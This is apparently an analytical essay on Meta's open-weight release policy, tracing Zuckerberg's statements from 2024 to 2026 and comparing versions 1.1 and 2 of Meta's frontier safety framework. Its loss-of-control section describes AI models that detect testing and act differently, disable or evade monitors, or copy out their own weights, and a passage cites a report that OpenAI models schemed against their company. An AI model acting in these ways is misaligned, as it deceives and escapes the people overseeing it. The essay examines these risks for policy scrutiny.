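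Even so, Zuckerberg did not present openness as a passing phase. He told Patel that investors saw open source as a temporary period before Meta made everything proprietary. He compared this to the emperor Augustus trying to establish a lasting peace among people who understood peace only as the interval before the next attack. In his view, investors did not understand that openness could leave many parties better off.

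Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again around the release of Llama 4 in spring 2025 and asked whether Meta would still need to build open models if other companies were building good ones. Zuckerberg was wary of relying on them. He thought some might be "dabbling", whereas openness had been fundamental to Meta, and he worried that they would stop building open models if Meta did. He cited Google's phone software, Android, which had started out open and had become "more and more closed" over time. The example also applies to Meta, because anyone who built on Llama had to consider whether Meta would one day close its models too.

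### Size, competitors and safety in July 2025

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". He said Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that there was still a need to empower people as much as possible.

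This wording commits Meta to very little, since a careful company could release all of its models or none of them. Zuckerberg did not describe the novel concerns or name any ability that would lead Meta to withhold a model.

He said more to investors later that day. Douglas Anmuth, a JPMorgan analyst, asked how his thinking about open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and tried to earn more from its infrastructure. Zuckerberg answered that he didn't think it had "particularly changed", according to Meta's official transcript, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta had always open-sourced some models and not others, and that it would keep producing leading open models while keeping some of its work closed.

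He then gave three reasons for withholding a model. Some models were becoming too big for most other people to use practically. Sharing models that big might mainly help competitors. And as developers approached "real superintelligence", they would face different safety concerns, which he said Meta had to take very seriously. Only the safety reason appears in the letter.

Size alone is a weak reason to withhold a model. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B even though it was too large for most users to run. A few months before the call, Zuckerberg told Patel that the "whole value" of an even larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, lay in distilling it into smaller models that people would actually run. He said a distilled model could keep 90 or 95% of the original's intelligence at a tenth of the size. A few organisations with enough hardware could therefore make a huge model useful to everyone else by distilling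 it. Meta could also do the distilling itself and publish only the smaller models, which would serve most users almost as well and give competitors less.

Zuckerberg had clearly changed his view of how releasing models affects competition. In 2024 he argued that a release gave away no great advantage, but he later thought it might mostly benefit rivals. The two views are compatible, because a leader has more to lose than a company level with its rivals. Meta was also spending far more by then, with expected capital expenditure of $66–72 billion for 2025, and Zuckerberg told Anmuth that he wanted what Meta built to go towards the best products for its own users. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue that year or the next. Given the high spending and the lack of meaningful revenue expected in the near term, investors would naturally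 ask why Meta was giving the models away.

### The 2026 case against keeping powerful models

A year later, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece published on 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) argued for spreading AI widely and for individual empowerment over centralised control. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he thought broad access to powerful systems could deal with many dangers, including cyberattacks. For others, including biological ones, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment.

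On 10 August Meta published Zuckerberg's full essay, "The Future is for Everyone". He argued that people disagree about what is good, so a single superintelligence could not act on everyone's values at once or be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers designed it. He wanted many people and businesses to have AI systems that pursue their own goals and check one another, as competitors do in a market. He thought that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one.

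The lawyer example works because a judge applies the same rules to both sides, and the loser usually survives and can appeal. Giving two people equally capable superintelligent weapons designers would not make them any safer. Zuckerberg nevertheless drew a general conclusion. He granted that releasing capable models carries risks, but argued that from this perspective the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", even if they did so in the name of safety.

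Zuckerberg planned to distribute superintelligence mostly through Meta's own products, without releasing the weights. Meta would offer everyone a personal agent with a free basic version, and an auction would set the price of extra computing power. He also promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. If the private mode works as he described, it would protect users from surveillance by Meta, but it would not let them keep the agent if Meta withdrew it or run a version Meta had not approved.

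Zuckerberg had made a version of this objection himself in April 2024, when he complained to Patel that a handful of companies with closed models could end up controlling the APIs and telling everyone else what they could build. A billion people using a free, closed agent from Meta would have more power against other people and institutions than they have today, but they would depend on Meta for it. Open weights would let them run the model without Meta, which matters if the aim is a balance of power that includes AI companies.

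Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg did support open weights. He called open source an important force against centralisation and opposed restrictions on the open-source ecosystem, including restrictions on foreign models. He gave the example of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and had relied on widely available models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

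Zuckerberg said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He explained the timing by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now up and running, an organisational reason unrelated to danger. He didn't say which models Meta would keep back, or why.

Zuckerberg also wrote in the essay that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and that because people want the most advanced model, "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was discussing competition between countries, but the same reasoning gives a company a reason to keep its best model closed until a better one has replaced it.

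### Limits in the August essay

Zuckerberg set no capability limit on open release, but he allowed for caution in several places. He expected law enforcement and the military to have more advanced models than the public "in some cases", and he thought the government should perhaps have an advantage in using new systems for a period. That would require someone to withhold those models from the public for a while. He did not explain how this fits with his aim of giving the government early access without delaying anyone else's.

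He also thought American laboratories might spend longer on safety when they were more than a few months ahead of foreign ones. In other cases, he wrote, even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead and make things worse. On this view, how long a laboratory should spend making a model safe depends partly on how close its competitors are.

The essay's exception for biology, which critics have described as an exception to Zuckerberg's strategy, is narrow. He recommended controls on the production and distribution of harmful materials and faster approval of treatments, and he wanted laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. He noted that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused a significant problem. He said developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to appear. This is reasonable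 advice for a company that can change or withdraw its model, but it comes too late for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

The same problem arises with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs better versions of itself. Zuckerberg thought that a laboratory that refused to devote much computing power to self-improvement would fall behind. But he also thought that a system that learned to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt could become more powerful than everyone else's AI combined, and so become the single superintelligence he feared. He proposed that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he thought laboratories should coordinate and adjust.

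He did not discuss whether Meta would publish the weights of such a system. Publishing them would make any adjustment very hard to coordinate, since everyone with a copy would have to agree. Publishing them also might not restore the balance of power, because those with the most computing power could improve their copies fastest.

Zuckerberg expected wide use to solve much of the remaining safety problem. He reasoned that people would not adopt personal agents they distrusted, so if billions of people were using and scrutinising them, developers would have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But adoption shows only that people trust the agents, and that trust can be misplaced. Platformer wrote that the question of control was no longer theoretical, given recent revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

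### Reversal or old reservation

Whether Meta has changed its mind depends partly on which of these statements one starts from.

| Statement | What might keep a model closed | Who decides | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 interview | A qualitative change that makes release irresponsible; harms Meta can't mitigate; the model becoming the product | Meta, one release at a time | If Meta judges release irresponsible, "then we won't" |
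| July 2025 letter | Novel safety concerns from superintelligence | Meta | A promise to be careful |
| July 2025 earnings call | Impractical size; help to competitors; safety near superintelligence | Meta | An expectation that some work will stay closed |
| August 2026 essay | Nothing specific | Meta, under safety criteria its board approves | A promise to release "some" models |

Those who see a reversal usually start from the July 2024 letter. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared the letter's claims about competition and safety with what Zuckerberg said a year later. It concluded that he seemed to be preparing for a future in which Meta's superintelligence "could be a lot less open", but acknowledged that he still intended to open-source some work. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2025) went further, calling the change a "critical pivot" away from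 Llama. Events in 2026 gave this reading more support. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* observed that Meta had seemingly abandoned open models earlier that year in favour of proprietary ones, and Zuckerberg's word "resume" implies that Meta had stopped.

Meta's defence rests on the April 2024 interview, where Zuckerberg gave both the safety reason and the commercial one before he wrote the letter. When Patel asked whether Meta would also open-source its future, more advanced models, Zuckerberg said he hoped so, "subject to all the questions that we just talked about". He therefore did not invent the safety exception in 2025 to excuse a business decision. Meta also remains interested in open models, which a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review listed first among its takeaways from the August essay.

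Meta is therefore right that the reservation is old. But Zuckerberg's assurance that Meta had never open-sourced everything is less informative than it sounds, because much of what it kept closed was product code, like Instagram's, and it had released the weights of its flagship language models from Llama 2 until Muse Spark. A developer deciding in 2024 whether to build on Llama would have looked at those flagships and the July letter, and found no warning in either that the next flagship might be closed.

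In April 2024, Meta's default was to release a model unless it found a reason not to. By August 2026, it was promising only to release some models, without saying why it might withhold the rest. Zuckerberg can truthfully say that the two statements are consistent, but only because "not everything" covers both withholding one dangerous model and releasing one small model while withholding all the others. His clearest commitment to withhold a dangerous model is also his oldest, and it depends on what Meta feels is responsible at the time.

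### A definition without a test

On the July 2025 call, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". By this definition, a model that could design viruses better than any virologist would not be superintelligent if it were worse than a child at some simple puzzle. He expected the safety concerns to begin as developers approached superintelligence, but did not say how close they would have to be.

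He has also used "superintelligence" much more loosely. PPC Land counted 55 uses of the word in the 6,542-word August essay, and 16 of "open source". Some refer to a single AI that dominates the world, others to a personal assistant that helps with baking, and others to systems that excel in one field, such as a superintelligent lawyer. In this last sense, superintelligence could arrive long before any AI surpasses people in every way.

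Zuckerberg's earlier view may explain why he has never named a level. In April 2024 he told Patel that he didn't believe in "a single threshold of intelligence", because people have different skills and AI would surpass them at one skill after another. This view is sensible, and it means that a developer who wants to withhold dangerous models has to set limits for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and test for them well before anyone would agree to call the model superintelligent.

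## How Meta's written framework decides on a release

Meta published limits on particular model abilities in February 2025 to fulfil a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, Meta and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments organised. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless it could mitigate them adequately. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds.

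The commitments let each company set its own thresholds and have no separate rule for open weights. A company that sets its thresholds high enough can therefore keep its promise and still release nearly everything it builds. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) said it intended to continue releasing models openly. It counted sharing weights as a safety benefit because outsiders could then assess the models themselves.

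### One model's path through version 1.1

In spring 2025, Meta's framework covered only "frontier" models, which Meta defined in two ways. The introduction included models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the appendix included only those that exceed them. Under the appendix's definition, Meta did not have to assess a model that only matched a rival's best closed model, even though publishing its weights would have made the same abilities available without the rival's controls.

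If the new model qualifies, Meta's staff write down what they expect it to do, how people will use it and how much computing power it will need. They then choose a "reference class" of comparable models, both Meta's and other developers', and measure the new model against it throughout training. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they also look for new dangers in advance.

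This search is called threat modelling, and it works backwards from disasters. Meta included an outcome in the framework only if it met four criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that experts can trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path.
- It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools and resources.
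- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that society could not correct it as it unfolded.

Six outcomes met the criteria. Three concern cybersecurity: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three concern weapons: the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

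For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, or ways a model could help bring it about. In one, small cells of people with little or moderate skill learn enough to carry out complex chemical and biological work. Meta also listed examples of the abilities a model would need, such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to explain science to non-experts. Meta withheld the detailed steps while it worked out how to balance transparency and security, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment exactly.

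Testing starts on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If the model is weak at the relevant abilities, training continues and the testers check again later. If it is strong, they run more demanding tests. These include red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The testers give the model tools that an attacker might use, and they consider how Meta plans to release it.

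Meta then gives the model one of three ratings. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. In that case, Meta stops development and restricts access to a few experts. A model is high-risk if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release such a model, and only a core research team may use it. A model that gives no significant uplift is moderate, and Meta may release it with mitigations that depend on the test results and the form of release.

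Decisions to stop development or withhold a model were provisional. Meta would add mitigations to a high-risk model until the risk fell to moderate, and could then release it. For a critical-risk model, it would add mitigations and also investigate whether other barriers could still prevent the threat scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as additional scenarios and rate the model again, possibly as high-risk. Development would stay suspended only if Meta found no further barriers and no adequate mitigations.

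The reason for this provision is that someone who can design a weapon may still be unable to get the materials, and a developer that ignored that obstacle would overestimate the danger. But the provision also allows Meta to change the test after a model has failed it. An independent reviewer might be able to tell a newly discovered barrier from one chosen so that the model would pass, but version 1.1 did not require independent review.

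Meta's reasoning about "uniquely enable" also contains a gap. Each scenario covers a step that an attacker must complete to cause the catastrophe. Meta argued that if its model does not uniquely enable this step, the step remains a barrier and nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. That follows if the model can't do the step at all, but not if the model and two rival models can all do it, because the step is then no longer a barrier even though no single model uniquely enables it.

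Finally, a leadership team reviews the risk that remains after mitigation. The team may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta said it would weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below critical risk, but gave no method because it considered both hard to quantify.

### What version 2 changed

Meta announced a new version of its framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new version, called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is much longer than version 1.1 and includes a change log.

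| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that exceed, or in one passage match, the most advanced ones | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as one already judged dangerous; also any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Tighter |
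| Test for critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Could substantially contribute to a scenario during continued development; or could uniquely enable one once deployed, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Tighter |
| Action if critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Test for high | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Could substantially contribute to a scenario once deployed | Similar or tighter |
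| Action if high | Do not release; mitigate to moderate | Deploy with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Looser in wording, similar in effect |
| Access inside Meta | A small number of experts if critical, a core research team if high | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
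| Tests for open weights | Must account for the planned form of release | Must also assume attackers who retrain the model | Tighter |
| Who approves release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |
| Public reporting | An intention to keep sharing model cards and papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed | Tighter |

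At the critical level, the new actions are partly a retreat. Under version 1.1, Meta had to pause first and then look for safeguards. Under version 2, it may continue as long as it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Without such safeguards, Meta must stop development under either version.

The "critical" label in version 2 also covers more models. In version 1.1 a model counted as critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk, so stopping was the obvious response. In version 2 a model can be critical because it is dangerous during development, before Meta has tried any safeguards. Meta could not reasonably promise to abandon every such model, but it could have kept the mandatory pause.

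At the high risk level, both versions require Meta to reduce the risk to moderate before release, though the older one says "do not release" and version 2 says "deploy with mitigations". Version 2 is stricter about evidence, because Meta must validate its mitigations as well as implement them. But the older wording made withholding the model the default, and a manager under pressure to ship might well read "deploy with mitigations" as making release the default.

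Meta said in its change log that it had replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both the high and critical ratings. That is not quite accurate for the high rating, which already depended on significant uplift. The change matters more for the critical rating, which in version 1.1 required that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under the new standard, a model need only be "a material factor" in the outcome. That phrase is vague, but a model can clearly meet it without being indispensable.

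The computing threshold applies to models regardless of their test scores. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. A model with 405 billion active weights therefore reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 41 trillion tokens. A model with a tenth as many would need ten times as much text, and a small model distilled from a larger one may fall far below the threshold. The capability criterion matters more for these models.

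Some changes to the cyber outcomes are harder to classify. Version 1.1 covered models that could break into a network protected by best practices. Version 2 covers models that could break into a network with protection typical of its kind, which is easier, so more models could qualify. But the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which would exclude some of those models.

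In both versions of the framework, Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The promise for high-risk models has no such qualification. Read literally, the more dangerous model gets the weaker guarantee. "Technically feasible" may be a realistic admission that no company can stop every attack, but "commercially practicable" also lets cost limit security.

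### Who makes the decision

Outsiders could not tell from version 1.1 of the framework which executives approved a release. In version 2, Meta named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Together they rate the model using tests done before safety mitigations are added, so Meta cannot describe a dangerous model as moderate merely because it has learned to refuse some requests.

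The framework is less clear about who makes the final decision. One passage allows the Chief AI Officer or the Director to approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer. It is therefore uncertain whether the Director can approve a release alone or, more importantly, block one that the Chief AI Officer wants.

Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired as chief AI officer in 2025, also leads the division that builds the Muse models, so the person who judges whether a model is safe enough is also responsible for finishing it. This has advantages, since he knows the models and can order more tests or delay a launch. Meta also requires the chief AI officer to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power.

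In version 2, the board of directors has only a general role in overseeing product and regulatory compliance. Zuckerberg announced a larger role in his August 2026 essay, saying that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that nobody, including himself, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He did not say whether the board would review models before release, or whether it could stop a model that failed the review.

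Outsiders can check these decisions against Meta's preparedness reports. Meta promises to describe its tests, safeguards and reasoning for each risk area, how much time the testers had, and any known problem that makes the results less reliable. It may remove trade secrets, but it must explain redactions as far as it safely can. The obligation covers closed as well as open models, which matters because outsiders cannot examine a closed model's weights.

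Meta must also update a report promptly when circumstances materially alter its assessment. Meta gives the example of a model moving from closed deployment to open release. So a favourable assessment of a model behind an API does not settle whether Meta may publish its weights.

### A model that helps but is not indispensable

A single case makes the two versions easier to compare. Suppose a model substantially helps people with little training work towards a known medium-impact weapon, although a determined person could get similar help elsewhere. Meta runs an uplift study in which three groups of 100 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. In the group with textbooks and the internet, 10 succeed, compared with 30 in the group that also has the best existing AI models and 34 in the group with Meta's new model.

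Under version 1.1, the model is not critical, because the scenario could occur without it. Whether it is high-risk depends on what it is compared with. Compared with textbooks and the internet, the model adds 24 successes per hundred people, which most experts would surely call significant. Meta would then have to withhold it until mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. Compared with existing AI models, it adds only four. Meta could reasonably call that insignificant, rate the model moderate and publish the weights.

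Version 1.1 also fails to classify a model that the novices can use to carry out the whole scenario but that is not uniquely necessary for doing so. The critical category requires a model to be uniquely necessary, and the high-risk category covers models that give uplift but do not enable any scenario. Meta presumably meant to treat such a model as at least high-risk, but the wording leaves a gap when several developers reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

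Version 2 closes that gap by classifying the model as at least high-risk, because it is a material factor in its users' success even if others could have used a rival's model. Meta may therefore deploy it only with validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Under Version 2, the next step depends on the form of release. If Meta offers the model through an API, it can count refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans as mitigations, and it tests them against people who have the same access as a customer. If Meta wants to publish the weights, it must assume that attackers can retrain the model. If retraining makes the model give dangerous help again, Meta cannot publish the weights, though it may still sell access.

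The model could even be critical under version 2. For chemical and biological risks, that rating includes models that could meaningfully contribute to a scenario before full deployment, for instance if someone steals the weights. A small cell of novices probably couldn't break into Meta's servers, but it could download a copy that someone else had stolen and posted, as happened with the first LLaMA. Zuckerberg has argued that most technology companies are far from making theft difficult, which would support the stricter rating.

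| | Compared with textbooks and the internet | Compared with existing AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | High: no release until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Possibly moderate: release |
| Version 2 | At least high: deploy only with validated mitigations | At least high if the "material factor" definition decides; possibly moderate if the uplift study does |

### Whose models belong in the baseline

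Neither version of the framework expressly allows Meta to relax a threshold because a competitor has released a dangerous model. But a competitor's release can have the same effect if Meta counts that model among the resources people already have (see the right-hand column of the table).

The baseline first matters when Meta chooses which outcomes to include. Under version 1.1, an outcome was net new if nobody could bring it about "with existing tools and resources". Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. A catastrophe would therefore stop being net new once people could cause it with existing AI models, and Meta could then have dropped it from the framework even though the danger had become real.

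In version 2, Meta added the words "but without access to general-purpose AI". An outcome that people could not bring about without such AI now stays in the framework, even if every AI company's models make it possible. This is an improvement, but it affects which dangers Meta considers, not how Meta rates a particular model.

The cyber scenarios have changed in a similar way. In version 1.1, Meta compared the cost of automated break-ins with the cost of black-market services. Criminals who sell those services can use AI too, so the baseline would have become cheaper as AI spread. In version 2, Meta compares the break-ins with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". That seems to exclude AI from the baseline, but Meta defines "Frontier AI" as models it is developing itself, so the baseline could still include rivals' models if the phrase is read literally. Meta probably didn't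 intend this, and it could remove the doubt by using the phrase "general-purpose AI" here as well.

Both versions define an uplift study the same way, with a control group that has access to existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Version 2 therefore excludes AI from the baseline when Meta selects outcomes but includes it when Meta measures how much a model helps. Its definition of "substantially contribute" does not require a comparison with other models, but Meta may use uplift studies to decide whether a model meets that definition.

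Meta can defend the wording with the argument from marginal risk. Real attackers use whatever tools are available, so a control group without AI would exaggerate the effect of Meta's release. In the example above, the difference of four successes is a better estimate of the immediate effect of one more open model than the difference of 24.

This defence works only if the attacker can use the existing models. A closed model may refuse to give the information it has, and its developer may notice the attempt and close the account. The phrase "existing AI models" covers both such a model and one that anybody can download and retrain. If the 30 successes in the example came from researchers using a rival's model with its refusals switched off, novices with ordinary accounts would succeed less often, and publishing Meta's weights would add many more than four successes.

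Even with a well-chosen control group, the risk can rise from one release to the next, because the next developer can use 34 successes as its baseline. Meta could make this visible by publishing two comparisons, one against a baseline without AI and one against models available to attackers. The first would show how dangerous the ability is, and the second how much the release adds to the danger. Version 2 already requires Meta to report how comparable models perform, so this would take little extra work.

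### Thresholds without numbers

Version 1.1 contains no numerical threshold that an outsider could use to judge whether uplift is significant. In a footnote, Meta explained that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive measures. Instead, experts would deliberate, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment.

Using expert judgment instead of a fixed benchmark score has some merit. A model may score well on a written biology test and still be of little use to someone whose experiment keeps failing. A fixed score could also become obsolete within months, or tempt developers to train a model to stay just below it. But two panels of experts could disagree about the same results, and nobody outside Meta could show that the company had crossed its own threshold.

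In version 2, Meta gave example figures, the most detailed of which are for cybersecurity. The first stage uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Meta gives the model ten attempts. If it succeeds in fewer than 75% of cases in every category of simple exercise, Meta rates its cyber risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and does not deploy the model until testers have tested it on harder exercises.

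Ten attempts make this a fairly sensitive alarm. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

This reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%, so a model that fails six times out of seven can trigger further testing. Meta's examples of what would actually earn a high rating include a model that takes over a realistic corporate network in at least one exercise without setting off the standard alarms. Another is an agent that can exploit a critical flaw in popular software, in an attack that could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

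The biological figures concern refusals more than ability. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta expects a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. It calls the figures illustrative, may raise them for riskier models or releases, and requires other evidence as well. Even as an example, 40% is surprisingly low for a safeguard against biological weapons, since a model could give unsafe answers to six out of ten requests under attack and still meet that figure.

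Meta still gives no figure for how much biological ability makes a model high-risk. It says it compares results, where possible, with expert performance or with other levels that would remove an existing obstacle for attackers. An outsider can therefore check some of Meta's cybersecurity conclusions against a stated cut-off, but has to rely on Meta's judgement about the uplift in the worked example. Version 2 requires Meta to publish its reasons, which makes that judgement easier to examine.

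### Dangers that need no human attacker

All six outcomes in version 1.1 involve people misusing a model. Meta left out cases in which an AI system pursues its own objectives against its operators' wishes, even though these are among the main worries about superintelligence. Meta said it kept the scope narrow to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes rather than spread its efforts across many theoretical ones. It recognised that a deceptive model might make tests unreliable and that automated AI research might strengthen a model's other abilities, but neither could lead to a critical rating by itself.

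Version 2 makes loss of control a separate risk area. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world. Meta looks for failures in evaluation before deployment and monitoring in operation, both of which developers rely on, rather than trying to predict every disaster that might follow.

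Evaluation might fail because new abilities appear faster than testers can assess them, or because a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Monitoring might fail because a model disables the monitor or learns to evade it. Meta starts with fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model passes one, it then faces harder tests, such as whether it can do the research work of a senior engineer at Meta.

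Meta also gives examples of acceptable behaviour for models that reach these checkpoints. These include a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and a score of at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Such tests put models in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the scores do not predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Even so, Meta does not explain why these levels would be acceptable in a system that can do AI research.

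Meta also sets a test for whether AI progress has sped up substantially. Models would have to master new benchmarks within six months of publication across several fields, and do so for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. This test is unusually concrete for such a framework. But the pattern takes time to appear, so a laboratory that waited for it might recognise the acceleration only after it was well under way.

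Meta thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including purely internal use. That is plausible for a system that escapes before anyone releases it. But recovery would be much harder after an open release, because Meta could not monitor the downloaded copies or switch them off. Version 2 has no separate loss-of-control threshold for open weights to reflect this difference.

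A model meets Meta's critical threshold if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. The clause most relevant to a superintelligent model extends this to novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". A poorly understood danger can therefore count against a model even without proof. But the clause still depends on "uniquely enable", so Meta could argue that it doesn't apply if a rival's system poses the same unknown danger.

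Meta has not yet set thresholds for some other possible paths to loss of control. These include a model copying its own weights out of the company, a model acquiring money or computing power, and people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI because they depend on it. Meta lists them as emerging areas that need more research, alongside nuclear and radiological risks and AI-controlled drone swarms. A gradual loss of human oversight fits the framework particularly badly, because an outcome must be instantaneous or irremediable to qualify. By the time such a loss was clearly irremediable, it would be too late to withhold the model that caused it.

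### The framework's new name in October 2026

Verdict reported that in August Meta assessed the small Muse Glimmer for open-weight release under the framework's April name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. By 15 October, Meta was calling it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said that the company had evaluated Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, in line with the framework, and that the model had "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

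The announcement refers readers to another post, "Developing capable models responsibly", for the framework and the particular considerations that open weights raise. The announcement does not list any changes from version 2, so readers cannot assume from it that the April definitions and actions still apply unchanged. The one measure it mentions that is specific to open release is additional safety post-training for Muse Spark Open, meaning further training after the main run to make the model behave more safely. Meta said the results showed strong safeguards across the risks it had measured.

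The announcement does not give the model's rating before mitigation. If Muse Spark Open was already moderate or lower, its release did not depend on the extra training, at least under the April rules. If it was high-risk, the training had to keep the risk down even after outsiders retrained the model. On the day of release, Meta published some detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Anyone could already download the weights before that report came out, so a mistake found in it would come too late for Meta to withhold them.

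## Whether safeguards hold once the weights are public

Under version 2 of its framework, Meta may release a high-risk model if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. All of Meta's safeguards count towards that reduction when it runs the model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, only those that still work on other people's computers count.

### What a download leaves behind

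Meta listed its main protections when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026. It filters the data a model learns from, trains the model to behave safely, adds guardrails to the product and uses automated systems to monitor live traffic. In its framework, Meta also mentions logging, strict rate limits, identity controls and classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It can close a user's account or withdraw the whole model.

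Data filtering and safety training shape the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets their effects. The other safeguards work outside the model, and Meta can't make anyone else run them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Works until someone removes it |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | In the weights | Works until someone teaches the model the missing material or supplies it in documents |
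| Filters on requests and answers | On the server | Works only if the new operator installs them |
| Monitoring of users over time | On the server | Works only if the new operator does it |
| Rate limits, identity checks and bans | On the server | Work only if the new operator imposes them |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | On the server | Meta can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch |

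Other companies can restore some of the missing safeguards. Cloud providers such as Together AI and Groq offer Muse Spark Open, the large open-weight model that Meta released in October, and they can filter and monitor what their own customers do. Meta's open-source tool LlamaFirewall also helps detect attempts to hijack a model. But these measures protect an honest operator against other people, so they don't help when the operator is the attacker.

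Refusals also protect less without monitoring. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, the rate that Meta's assistant, Meta AI, achieved on one biology test in April. If someone tries 50 different requests and the outcomes are independent, their chance of getting at least one answer is

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%*

When this person uses the model on Meta's servers, Meta can see the refusals and close the account well before the fiftieth attempt. On a private machine, nobody monitors the refusals, so the person can keep trying. The same refusal rate therefore provides much less protection in an open model, even if nobody alters the weights.

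Meta can keep some of the framework's promises only while it controls the model. It requires mitigations "throughout the model lifecycle" once a model reaches an operational threshold. It also says that a model with minor modifications remains subject to at least equivalent mitigations, and that it will keep monitoring how well its mitigations work after deployment. Meta can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, so those copies are protected only as long as the safeguards in the weights last.

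### How long safeguards in the weights last

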